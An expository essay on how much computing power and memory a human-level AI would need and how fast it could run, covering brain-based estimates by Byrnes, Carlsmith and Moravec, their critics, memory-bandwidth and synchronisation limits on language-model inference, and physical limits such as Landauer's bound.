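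Vision software can save computation by processing only part of each image. A program can start with one pixel in every sixteen, which reduces a 320 by 240 picture to 80 by 60, and examine the rest only where something looks interesting. Once it has found its target, it can crop later frames to a small rectangle around it. An engineer who wrote vision software by hand once used cropping to take a program from 8 frames a second at full processor load to 30 frames a second at 5 per cent load, which is 75 times less work per frame. Some image sensors can average blocks of pixels or send only a chosen rectangle, so the processor never receives the rest. Human eyes similarly see sharply in only about one degree of the visual field.

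On an 80 by 60 picture, the critic's filter takes 0.07 seconds per frame, or about 0.2 seconds for all three, which is fast enough for a gentle throw. The sensor now does part of the work, and a strict count would include it. But the objection shows only that a 286 cannot process every pixel, and a mind may not have to, since blind people think without any video.

Byrnes also doubts that a 286 has enough memory. It can address at most 16 megabytes, and clever software can't make that hold more than 16 megabytes of information. He suspects that the world is too complicated for that to be enough, and that the chip is too slow to work out afresh whatever it can't store. A disk would hold more but would be slow to read. This seems a better objection than the one about pixels, because a mind can ignore most of a picture but can't use knowledge that it neither stores nor has time to derive. How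 strong the objection is depends on how much a person knows.

### Byrnes's estimate from the brain

Byrnes mainly considers a machine that many people own, a gaming PC with an RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia released in 2022. He asks whether it could run, rather than train, an AGI that does new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He assumes that programmers have had about three years to improve the algorithm. He gives a 75 per cent probability that one such PC would be enough to run the AGI at human speed, and an 85 per cent probability that a gaming PC bought in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

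He treats the brain as an upper bound, since a brain is a working example of human-level intelligence. For the amount of computing it does, he adapts a calculation by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Neurons signal to one another by sending electrical pulses, known as spikes, to junctions called synapses. The number of synapses, multiplied by the rate at which spikes reach each one and by the arithmetic that each arrival is worth, gives

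10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 operation per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

FLOP/s means floating-point operations (arithmetic on decimal numbers) per second. If a spike's only relevant effect is to raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage by a certain amount, one operation per spike is enough, because a computer can represent that effect as one addition. Byrnes mentions a model of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, that needs even less, "just some ANDs and ORs". The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to the top of the range.

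Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ very conservative because copying neurons is a wasteful way to run whatever algorithm they carry out. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can take far longer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. In another example, a programmer struggled to make a perfect imitation of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console that ran at about 3 megahertz, run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Imitations that were good enough to play had worked on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes would lower the estimate by another factor of perhaps 100 to account for this, though he admits he has no justification for the number.

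His estimate of memory starts from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers. He guesses that it would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and that it contains 100 times as much knowledge as any person has about the things it covers, such as grammar, celebrities and insects. A person's knowledge of those things would then take about one gigabyte. At least a tenth of the cortex seems to store such knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes, or 10¹¹ bits. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount. Ten gigabytes is about 600 times as much memory as a 286 can address.

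The result implies that each synapse stores only a thousandth of a bit. Byrnes finds this plausible because synapses calculate as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations might need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex also has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, while a computer can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

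In 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A commenter had reminded him of Kim Peek, an American savant who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books, mostly word for word. Even well compressed, they might take up 3 gigabytes or more, and Byrnes now felt more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes than with 10. He had also confused the information a brain holds with the capacity it needs. A learner may have to keep track of a great many unlikely ideas in case one proves right, and that takes space even if nearly all of them are worthless. He kept his estimate of 75 per cent, partly because he thinks this record-keeping matters less than 1 per cent of the time. But 100 gigabytes would not fit in the RTX 4090's own 24 gigabytes of memory, which weakened the case for a single card.

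### Would one graphics card really do?

Jacob Cannell, who has argued elsewhere that the brain is already close to the physical limits of energy efficiency, objected in the comments that the card's rated speed is misleading because the card reaches it only when multiplying tables of mostly nonzero numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so a table of them would be mostly zeros, and the card would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. Cannell estimates that running the brain's connections this way would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. He also expects memory bandwidth to limit a card that runs one mind at a time, and estimates that a brain-sized model would need about 100 cards.

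Cannell also argues that the brain uses extra memory to save time, as a multiplication table does. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but it has to use all its parameters to compute a single point. A larger store arranged as a tree can find the same point in a few steps. If the brain uses the larger, faster kind of storage, compressing its knowledge into 10 gigabytes would increase the number of operations needed.

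Byrnes replied that, if so, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does, but it seems to get less. He equates one forward and backward pass through GPT-3, about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, with 0.3 seconds of human thought. A tenth of the cortex would perform 3 × 10¹² operations in that time, ten times as many. Cannell repeated the calculation with different inputs and found the brain and GPT-3 roughly equal, with the brain learning from perhaps 100 times less data. All of this depends on equating a pass through GPT-3 with a third of a second of thought, and nobody has a way to measure that.

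Other commenters also disputed the memory figure. An engineer who works on AI chips estimated 68 terabytes, at one byte per synapse, which would take roughly 960 of Nvidia's A100 chips and might cost $50 million. When questioned, the engineer agreed that an AGI probably wouldn't need exactly that much. Another commenter pointed out that Byrnes's method assumes that language models already hold all the information that human-level language requires. Byrnes himself acknowledges that his memory argument might be "deeply confused", in which case an AGI might need 10 to 100 terabytes.

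These objections seriously weaken the claim about a gaming PC. They are much weaker against the idea that human-level thought needs little hardware by the AI industry's standards, because the critics' own estimates are between a hundred and a thousand chips.

### Other estimates

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a wider range than Byrnes's. He allows for as many as 10¹⁵ synapses and up to 100 operations per spike. Both writers use low spike rates, whereas many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per neuron per second. The brain's energy supply is good evidence for the low rates. According to one calculation Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

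A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires, and the cost depends heavily on how much detail it needs. For 10¹¹ neurons, Carlsmith gives these figures:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Simple unit like those in artificial neural networks | 10¹³ |
| Simplified spiking neuron | 10¹⁵ |
| Equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane | 10¹⁷ |
| Neural network trained to imitate one very detailed neuron | 10²¹ |

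Carlsmith suspects that the membrane equations include more detail than is necessary. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and sees less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Neuroscientists have no consensus about this. They have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the small worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

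Byrnes and Carlsmith share a method, so their rough agreement is not independent support. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on what part of the nervous system does, rather than on a count of synapses. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) compared the edge and motion detectors in the human retina with computer vision programs that do similar work, and concluded that the retina's work is equivalent to 1,000 million instructions per second. The brain is 100,000 times larger, so he scaled this up to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. An earlier version of the argument gave 10¹³, the figure that Yudkowsky gives to a fictional Moravec in his dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

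Multiplying by 100,000 assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing for its size as the retina. Carlsmith gives this kind of estimate less weight because of this assumption and because it is unclear how much of the retina's work the programs reproduce. Newer models of retinal neurons imply higher estimates, though he considers them weak evidence too.

Yudkowsky objects to all such comparisons. In the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he points out that people and AI systems both consume power, but in such different ways that nobody would estimate one's consumption from the other's, and he expects the same to be true of computation. This is a good reason to distrust a brain estimate as a forecast of how much computation the first AGI will use. It is a weaker objection to treating the estimate as an upper bound on how much is needed, because an upper bound requires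 only one method that works.

The highest figure comes from the forecasting website Metaculus. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast among 108 forecasters was that an AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. He thinks this is at least 3,000 times too high, and wonders whether the forecasters assumed that no important new algorithms would appear. They were also predicting what engineers will have built by then, which is weak evidence of how small the best program could be. Their test for AGI was much easier than matching von Neumann, and Byrnes allows that an enormous language model might pass it by brute force.

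### Could a program need far less than the brain?

A small computation can certainly outperform people on narrow tasks. Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who remarked in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess much better than a person. Chess once seemed to draw on all of a player's intelligence. Christiano believed that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but said that nobody knows how much better. He found it conceivable that a mind only as clever as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat people at both.

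Byrnes checks the comparison by setting AlphaZero's network, which he thinks has fewer than 50 million parameters, against a honey bee's roughly one billion synapses. This compares only storage. AlphaZero ran its network tens of thousands of times a second on specialised chips, performing far more operations than a bee.

Pocket Fritz 4, a chess program for mobile phones, is a better example. In 2009 it won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance, on a phone whose processor ran at about 500 million cycles a second. That is similar to a bee's brain, which does 100 million to a billion operations a second by Byrnes's rule of one operation per spike. The insect comparison therefore favours the computer a little, but the phone still did about 200,000 times fewer operations a second than the 10¹⁴ of a human brain.

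The phone also weakens Moravec's check on his own estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the brain's computing power on Moravec's scale. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only one thirtieth efficient at chess, so the match seemed to confirm the retina figure. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and Pocket Fritz examined fewer than 20,000. Applied to the better program, the same reasoning would imply either that Kasparov's brain was far less efficient at chess or that it had far less computing power than Moravec estimated.

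For AI in general, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could still make training about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient, which would be equivalent to having about a trillion times more hardware.

The first part compares AI with people. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet built, would take about 10²⁹ if the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 repeated itself. Training could become at least 5 orders of magnitude more efficient if each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's. The second part asks how far software could surpass the brain. People spend little of their time on focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution found the brain's algorithms by blind search under biological constraints. Forethought adds 4 to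 10 orders of magnitude for these limitations, an estimate it takes from a separate paper by Davidson and Houlden. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

Forethought describes the note as rough. The note's weakest assumption is that an operation in GPT-6 is exactly as useful as one in a brain. Byrnes and Cannell could not settle how the two compare even for GPT-3 and language. If GPT-6's operations are more useful than the brain's, its training has achieved more than a human education does, and the first 5 orders of magnitude are an overestimate.

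The second part can't be applied directly to Yudkowsky's claim, because much of its range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude comes from better teaching material. Such material reduces the computation needed for learning but doesn't directly reduce the computation needed for each thought. A 286 is about 50 million times slower than Byrnes's 10¹⁴, and that gap of between 7 and 8 orders of magnitude does fall inside the range. Some of the saving would carry over, because a well-trained small model can replace a badly trained large one, but nobody has worked out how much.

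### Why nobody has a lower bound

Estimates based on synapses and the retina, if right, show how much computing is enough for human-level thought, but the minimum could be anywhere below that. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is an old one. A builder can count its bricks and learn that 100,000 are enough, but can't tell from the count whether a cleverer design would need 50,000 or 500.

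Christiano gave Carlsmith one reason to think that the minimum computing needed for human-level thought might not be far below what the brain uses. He expects that at least some tasks take up most of the brain's resources, even though the brain does them almost as efficiently as possible. If so, a machine that had to do everything a person can do would need nearly as much computing as a brain, even if chess needs almost none. This remains a conjecture, which Carlsmith did not investigate.

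Direct attempts to find the minimum hardware have not got far. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a forum post, treats it as fairly certain that a Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, could not run an AGI, because a plain list of 10,000 English words takes 76 kilobytes, before any definitions. The post's argument about the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer with 8 megabytes, is weaker. Programmers have had that much computing power for decades without producing an AGI, but this shows only that the program is hard to find, if it exists. The smallest machine that the author feels fairly certain could run a superintelligence is a supercomputer 2.4 trillion times faster than the Commodore.

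The gap greatly affects speed. The table below shows how fast a human-level mind would run on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, if computing were the only limit and the work could use the whole machine. It treats different kinds of operation as equal. The figure for the 1995 computer is Moravec's.

| Estimate | Operations per second at human speed | Speed on the machine |
|---|---|---|
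| Yudkowsky, 286 | 2 million | 500 million times human |
| Yudkowsky, 1995 home computer | 30 million | 30 million times human |
| Byrnes's upper bound, and Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 10 times human |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | Human |
| Cannell, with a graphics card's wasted work | 10¹⁷ | A hundredth of human |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10¹⁷ | A three-hundredth of human |

In the top row, the mind would do about sixteen years of human thinking in one second, so it would spend almost all its time waiting for data and replies. In the bottom row, it would need 300 machines to keep up with a person, and more processors would help it a great deal.

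All these speeds assume that data reaches the processor fast enough. Carlsmith makes the same assumption throughout his report, but he warns that in practice AI and brain simulations are often limited by something other than the number of operations per second. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

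## Memory traffic and serial delay in today's machines

When today's AI chips run a language model for a single user, they cannot fetch data from memory fast enough to keep their arithmetic units busy. One of the fastest widely used chips, running a medium-sized model, can write at most about 57 tokens a second. Its clock ticks more than a billion times a second, so each token takes tens of millions of ticks, and the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99 per cent of that time. A neuron rarely fires more than a hundred times a second, but dividing the chip's clock rate by that figure, which gives a ratio of ten million, overstates the chip's speed advantage over a brain.

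### One token, step by step

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers learned in training. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion of them, arranged in 80 layers. To write a token, the machine represents the latest token as a list of several thousand numbers. It multiplies that list by the tables of weights in the first layer, passes the result to the second layer, and so on. The last layer gives a score for every possible next token, and the machine picks one. It must finish each layer before starting the next, and pick each token before starting on the one after it.

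In a model with 70 billion weights, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token needs about 140 billion operations. Nvidia's B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations a second and could do them in 0.06 milliseconds. But the processor must first fetch the weights from separate memory next to it. At two bytes each, they fill 140 gigabytes, and the B200 reads 8 terabytes a second, so fetching them takes 17.5 milliseconds. The processor has to fetch them again for every token because its own fast memory is far too small to hold them.

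Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use this to calculate a ceiling on the speed of a single stream of text:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Dividing the B200's memory bandwidth of 8 × 10¹² bytes a second by the 1.4 × 10¹¹ bytes of weights gives 57 tokens a second. For the older H100, which reads 3.35 terabytes a second, the result is 24. Adding arithmetic units would not raise either speed, but storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would quadruple both. For a flagship phone running a model with 8 billion 4-bit weights, the same formula gives 19 tokens a second, and Patel and Singh note that phones do run at about that speed.

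The formula counts the weights that the machine reads, which may be fewer than it stores. Mixtral, a model made of many specialised parts, has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for each token, so its ceiling on a B200 is about 310 tokens a second. The machine must also reread its stored results for the earlier text, known as the key-value cache. For Llama 3 70B, this cache grows from 1.3 gigabytes after 4,000 tokens to 43 gigabytes after 128,000, which lowers the B200's ceiling from 57 to 44 tokens a second.

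Reading a prompt is much faster than writing an answer. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the machine can process them together and use each weight thousands of times after fetching it once. If arithmetic were the only limit, the B200 could read about 16,000 tokens a second. A language model is therefore compute-bound while it takes in a document and memory-bound while it writes out its own reasoning. (Either rate is a trickle by the standards of a network cable.)

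### The roofline and the least possible traffic

Engineers use the roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson devised, to work out which of the two limits applies. If a program's arithmetic intensity is *I* operations per byte, the fastest it can run is

the smaller of *C* and *m* × *I*

where *C* is the processor's speed and *m* the memory bandwidth, as before. On a graph the limit rises in a straight line as *I* increases and then goes flat, like one side of a roof. The B200's line goes flat at 281 operations per byte. Writing text for one user takes about one operation per byte, since each two-byte weight needs two operations, so the chip achieves 1/281 of its rated speed. Newer chips have made this mismatch worse. Between Nvidia's A100 and the B200, arithmetic became about seven times faster and memory only four times faster.

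Companies recover most of the unused arithmetic capacity by serving many users at once, because the processor can read each weight once and apply it to every user's text. *SiFAR* (2026) explains that this raises total throughput but increases latency. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), an A100 running a model with 7 billion weights can generate up to 145 tokens a second in a single session, while its arithmetic units could produce on the order of 10,000 a second for all users together.

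In 1981, Hong Jia-Wei and H. T. Kung found a way to prove that a computation needs at least a certain amount of memory traffic, however cleverly it is programmed. They represented the computation as a game in which a red pebble on a value means that it is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means that it is in slow memory. The player has only *S* red pebbles, can calculate a value only when all its inputs have red pebbles, and tries to move values between the two memories as few times as possible. Hong and Kung proved that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the school method takes at least on the order of *n*³/√*S* moves, in whatever order the program does the steps.

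With fast memory for 50 million numbers, √*S* is about 7,000, so each number fetched can be used in roughly 7,000 operations. That is well above the B200's threshold, so large multiplications can keep the processor busy. FlashAttention's gain was possible because the standard program moved far more data than necessary. Writing a single token offers no such saving, because it multiplies each table of weights by one list of numbers and uses every weight once. A program must therefore read every weight at least once unless fast memory already holds it.

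Hong and Kung's bound applies to a fixed set of operations, so an algorithm with different operations has a different bound. An ideal algorithm might use fewer weights or use each weight more times per read. Engineers already do the second with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If several guesses are right, one read of the weights yields several tokens.

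### Many chips working on one token

Chips can also share the reading. If eight B200s each hold an eighth of every layer, together they read 64 terabytes a second. But each chip then has only part of the result, so the chips must exchange partial results and wait for one another several times in every layer.

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, modelled the effect of these waits at Nvidia. They take the time per token to be the computing time or the memory time, whichever is longer, plus the time for synchronisation. They assume three synchronisations per layer, each of which takes 0.2 microseconds among fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds among more. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and so needs 240 synchronisations per token. With these delays, B200s would run it as follows (times in microseconds):

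| Chips sharing every layer | Reading weights | Synchronising | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,500 | 0 | 57 |
| 8 | 2,190 | 48 | 450 |
| 32 | 547 | 360 | 1,100 |
| 128 | 137 | 360 | 2,000 |
| Unlimited memory bandwidth | 0 | 360 | 2,800 |

At about 49 chips, synchronising takes as long as reading from memory. Beyond that, synchronising is the main limit, and faster memory helps less and less. Davies and colleagues stop at 128 chips because they expect larger groups to take too long to synchronise.

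Another way to speed up reading is to keep the weights on the processor chip. Cerebras makes a chip out of an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes and would need four of these wafers. A token passes through the wafers in turn, so reading all the weights at 21 petabytes a second takes 6.7 microseconds. The bandwidth ceiling is therefore about 150,000 tokens a second, over 2,600 times that of the B200.

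Synchronisation makes that speed unreachable. Davies and colleagues assume that each synchronisation takes 0.8 microseconds on a wafer-sized chip of their own design. The 240 synchronisations for each token therefore take 192 microseconds, which limits the model to about 5,000 tokens a second. Reading the weights then accounts for 3 per cent of the time.

Groq's chips also keep weights next to the arithmetic units, but each holds only 230 megabytes. Patel and Singh describe a system of 576 chips, filling about nine racks, that generates around 300 tokens a second per user with a 70-billion-weight Llama, about ten times as fast as H100s. Chips that hold later layers have to wait for the earlier layers to finish, so the 576 can't all read at once. If they could, they would read all the weights in about 3 microseconds.

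Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware can easily reach 2,000 tokens a second for one user. They think 10,000 will require smaller models, shorter texts or algorithms that do more in parallel. Their estimates leave out software delays and assume nearly perfect use of memory, so real machines should be slower.

### Measured speeds

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) measured how far chips fall short of the speed their memory bandwidth would allow. It tested three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia chips, writing one stream of text at a time. With one of the models and a short text, the L4, a cheap chip with slow memory, reached 81 per cent of its bandwidth ceiling, while the H100 reached 27 per cent. The H100's memory is 11 times as fast as the L4's, but the chip wrote text only about 3.7 times as fast.

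Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the main computer takes to launch the many small programs that make up a layer. Launching them takes up a small part of each step on a slow chip but can take up a large part on a fast one. To test this, he recorded the whole sequence of launches once and replayed it as a unit, which made the H100 26 per cent faster and the L4 only 3 per cent faster.

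The test supports his view of the direction of the effect, but the effect explains only part of the shortfall. A 26 per cent gain raises the H100 from 27 to only 34 per cent of the speed its memory allows. His results also depend on the software he used. On the L4, one program for 4-bit weights made the model 3.6 times faster than with 16-bit weights, close to the fourfold gain the formula predicts, while another made it only 1.4 times faster.

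Chips with on-chip memory fall even further below their bandwidth ceilings. In a 2025 essay, *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Branwen cites a benchmark in which Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-weight Llama at 1,500 tokens a second. At that speed, each token takes 0.67 milliseconds, or about 8 microseconds per layer. The speed is a hundredth of the ceiling set by the wafer's memory bandwidth, but 26 times the ceiling for a single B200.

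### Giving up throughput for speed

These speeds soon overtook a well-known estimate. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil estimated 50 tokens a second and used this figure to explain why nobody had seen language models run much faster. Groq's 300 tokens a second is six times his figure and Cerebras's 1,500 is 30 times, though his typical model had 100 layers and the model they ran has 80.

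Erdil got 100 microseconds per matrix multiplication by requiring the chip to work near its full rated speed, which it can do only on large multiplications. In his data, an A100 can finish a small one in about 4.5 microseconds. At that pace, the 200 multiplications behind each token would take 0.9 milliseconds instead of 20, for about 1,100 tokens a second. His estimate therefore applies to chips used economically. An owner who accepts more idle capacity can split each multiplication among many chips and finish sooner.

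An earlier post by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt, *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, works out what that extra speed requires. (A forward pass runs through all the layers once and produces one token.) Suppose engineers cut each table of weights into square blocks, give one block to each chip, and process several users' texts together. They choose the smallest blocks and the fewest users that keep the arithmetic units fully busy.

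If the side of each block is *k* times shorter and the system serves *k* times fewer users at once, each chip has *k*² times less data to move and *k*³ times less arithmetic to do. Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic, so the step gets *k*² times faster. But each chip's throughput falls by a factor of *k*, because it does *k*³ times less work in *k*² times less time. With *k* = 3, every user's text appears nine times as fast, and each chip does a third as much useful work per second.

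Splitting the work into smaller blocks stops making a model faster once fixed delays take up most of each step. Steinhardt estimates that memory and network delays add 1 to 2 microseconds to each matrix multiplication, however small the blocks are, and very small blocks may add more. For a cluster of A100s, he estimates that each multiplication takes 4 to 5 microseconds in practice, including about 1.5 of fixed delay. A model with 160 multiplications in a row would then take about 0.7 milliseconds per token, compared with the roughly 250 milliseconds he estimates a person takes to read a word.

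The fixed delay alone adds up to 0.24 milliseconds over 160 multiplications, so the A100 cluster can become only about three times faster than Steinhardt's estimate, however much throughput the owner gives up. An owner who starts from slow, economical settings such as Erdil's can gain a lot from the *k*² rule, but one who has already spread the model over hundreds of chips can gain only a little.

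Steinhardt also assumes that the machine can process every large operation for many users together. Attention breaks this assumption because each user has a separate cache, and the problem grows as texts get longer. He treats this as a forced loss of throughput and thinks it would not change the analysis much.

### Branwen's ten routes

Branwen argues that 1,500 tokens a second is far from any limit and lists ten ways to go faster. Some reduce the number of tokens. Designers could invent a programming language for models to write, with a very terse notation and an enormous library of ready-made functions, so that a whole program took only a few tokens. A model's written-out reasoning is also wasteful, and developers could shorten it by cutting useless branches and using a larger vocabulary. They could then train the model to reason in its internal numbers instead of words, and finally to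 compress that reasoning into a few forward passes.

Developers can also make each token faster by storing weights with fewer bits, removing the least useful weights, training a small model to imitate a large one, or merging several layers into one wide layer. A model can skip its remaining layers when a token is easy to predict. It can also run several short lines of reasoning in parallel and keep the best, or prepare for a user's likely answers before the user replies.

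The remaining routes change the hardware. Manufacturers could run chips at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, build chips for language models alone, or compute with light. They could also build a model's final weights into the circuitry. A multiplier that always uses the same number doesn't have to fetch it, so this would remove the largest part of the B200's time per token. Branwen gives the start-up Etched as an example, though Patel and Singh list it only as a designer of chips for the transformer, the type of network that nearly all language models use. Developers could go further and retrain the model into a single mass of logic gates with no separate layers, which could also shorten the chain of steps.

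Branwen starts from a programming task that took 1,500 milliseconds and would not be surprised if all these routes together brought it down to about 10, a 150-fold gain. Savings in tokens, layers and hardware multiply, so if developers cut the tokens tenfold and the layers fourfold, faster hardware would have to supply less than another fourfold.

The main weakness is that a pruned model with fewer layers usually gives worse answers. Branwen suggests running ten fast copies in parallel and using another to pick the best result, which he thinks could match a model ten times larger. Nobody has tested the whole combination. A general intelligence also could not learn by changing weights built into the silicon. It would need to store anything new in ordinary memory and read that memory as it thought.

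### The dispute over clock speed

A well-known argument that machines could think thousands of times faster than people is also based on fixed circuitry. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most a hundred times a second. It argues that even if doing the work of one spike took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, AIs could think 10,000 times faster than people "on current hardware" (10⁹ ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100).

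The supplement explains that this claim is about what is possible in principle, with today's transistors as a lower limit on what physics allows. It describes a device with enough transistors to record which neurons are firing and enough fixed circuits to work out which will fire next. A device this simple would probably miss much of what neurons do, and it could not learn. The allowance of 1,000 steps is meant to cover the missing detail. It includes only steps that must happen in sequence, because any number of transistors can work in parallel. Nobody knows how many sequential steps it takes to work out whether a neuron will fire, but *If Anyone Builds It* considers a minimum well over 1,000 unlikely.

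Erdil objects that a clock cycle does not correspond to any useful piece of thinking. An A100 takes about 30 cycles to reach its nearest fast memory and 200 to 350 to reach the next level. He also compares speeds on actual tasks. Computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. Their advantage is much smaller at writing, which is harder: a model producing 50 tokens a second writes perhaps 20 words a second, while a quick typist writes one. Larger models write better but take longer over each token. Erdil therefore prefers to compare total operations per second.

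One commenter replied that neurons have the same problem, because no useful thought takes a single spike. This is true, but the clock ratio would then be a good guide only if brains and chips needed similar numbers of steps, and they don't. The 250 milliseconds that a person takes to read a word leave room for about 25 spikes in a row. Cerebras's 0.67 milliseconds per token contain several hundred thousand ticks. By that measure the machine is about 375 times faster than the reader, which is impressive but a long way from ten million. (A token is not quite a word, and writing one is a different task from reading one.)

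Erdil is right that existing machines spend most of their ticks moving data and waiting for it. The supplement's phrase "on current hardware" is true of current transistors but misleading about current AI chips. His objection does not refute the claim about what is possible in principle, because the imagined device has no weights to fetch. That device would be enormous, however. The commenter who estimated a millionfold speed-up from dedicated hardware proposed one multiplier for each of a model's 175 billion weights. An H100 has about 560,000 multipliers, so the machine would need about 310,000 times as many, spread over perhaps 10,000 chips.

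Erdil objected that signals need time to cross such a large machine. The commenter thought nobody would build it anyway, because slower machines that share their circuits among many tasks earn more from the same silicon and power. This difference in earnings explains the speed of commercial systems fairly well, but it sets no upper limit for an owner who wants one very fast mind and can pay for it.

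### A thousand chips and a thousand minds

Cannell argues that memory bandwidth limits how fast an AGI can run. He says a graphics processor does about as many operations a second as a brain but has about a thousandth of the memory and memory bandwidth. A network the size of a brain therefore needs about a thousand processors, and their arithmetic units sit nearly idle unless the machine runs about a thousand copies of the network at once, each at brain speed. By his argument, a million processors could run a million minds at brain speed but could not run any of them a thousand times faster.

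The first half of the argument roughly holds for the B200. If a mind has 10¹⁴ synapses, each stored in one byte, and the machine reads and updates all of them 100 times a second, then storing them takes about 520 B200s and reading them fast enough takes 1,250. Those 1,250 chips could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At two operations per synapse per update, one mind uses 2 × 10¹⁶, so the chips could do the arithmetic for about 140 minds. That is fewer than Cannell's thousand, but a single mind still could not use most of the machine's computing power.

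An owner can use extra chips to speed up one mind instead of running more minds. Spreading the same network over more chips leaves each chip with less to read. In the model by Davies and colleagues, a single user of Llama 3 405B gets 86 tokens a second from 8 chips and 776 from 128, so sixteen times as many chips make the network run about nine times faster.

Cannell is right that this can't continue indefinitely, because the chips must synchronise. How far it can go for a brain-sized network depends on delays that nobody has measured at that scale. If 125,000 B200s shared one such network, they could read all its synapses in 0.1 milliseconds. Suppose each update needed only one synchronisation, which took another 0.1 milliseconds (almost 70 times what Davies and colleagues assume for 128 chips). An update would then take 0.2 milliseconds instead of the brain's 10, so the mind would run 50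 times faster than a person. This assumes that the connections between the chips could deliver all the spikes in that time, which might be the harder problem. The 50-fold speedup would also require a hundred times as many chips.

Cannell's claim is about processors that keep memory and arithmetic apart. He expects chips that combine the two, as the brain does, to eventually reach both brain scale and high speed. Such chips are at an early stage. Patel and Singh report that a Samsung prototype with arithmetic units inside its memory ran a model of 1.3 billion weights about 1.6 times as fast as an A100. They also report that chips modelled on neurons cannot yet run the largest language models.

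The argument also depends on how much memory a mind needs, which Cannell and Byrnes disagreed about. If Byrnes's 100 gigabytes is enough, the whole mind fits on one B200, which can read it 80 times a second. The same chip could read a 10-gigabyte mind 800 times a second. A mind that fitted into a 286's 16 megabytes would take up less than a tenth of the memory on one Groq chip, which could read it five million times a second.

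Shrinking a mind's memory can make the mind faster even if the number of operations stays the same. Once the mind is small enough to stay on the chip, memory traffic takes very little time. The mind's speed then depends on how many steps must run in sequence and how quickly a circuit can complete each one.

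## Physical ceilings on computing and communication

Physics limits how fast a circuit can complete a step. Computing gives off heat, matter takes time to change from one state to another, and no signal travels faster than light. For machines made of ordinary matter, heat and signal delay become a problem long before the time matter takes to change state does.

### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

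*kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The laws of physics are in principle reversible, so two different past states never lead to the same present state. Resetting a memory cell to 0 therefore can't destroy the information about whether it held a 0 or a 1. That information passes into the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat.

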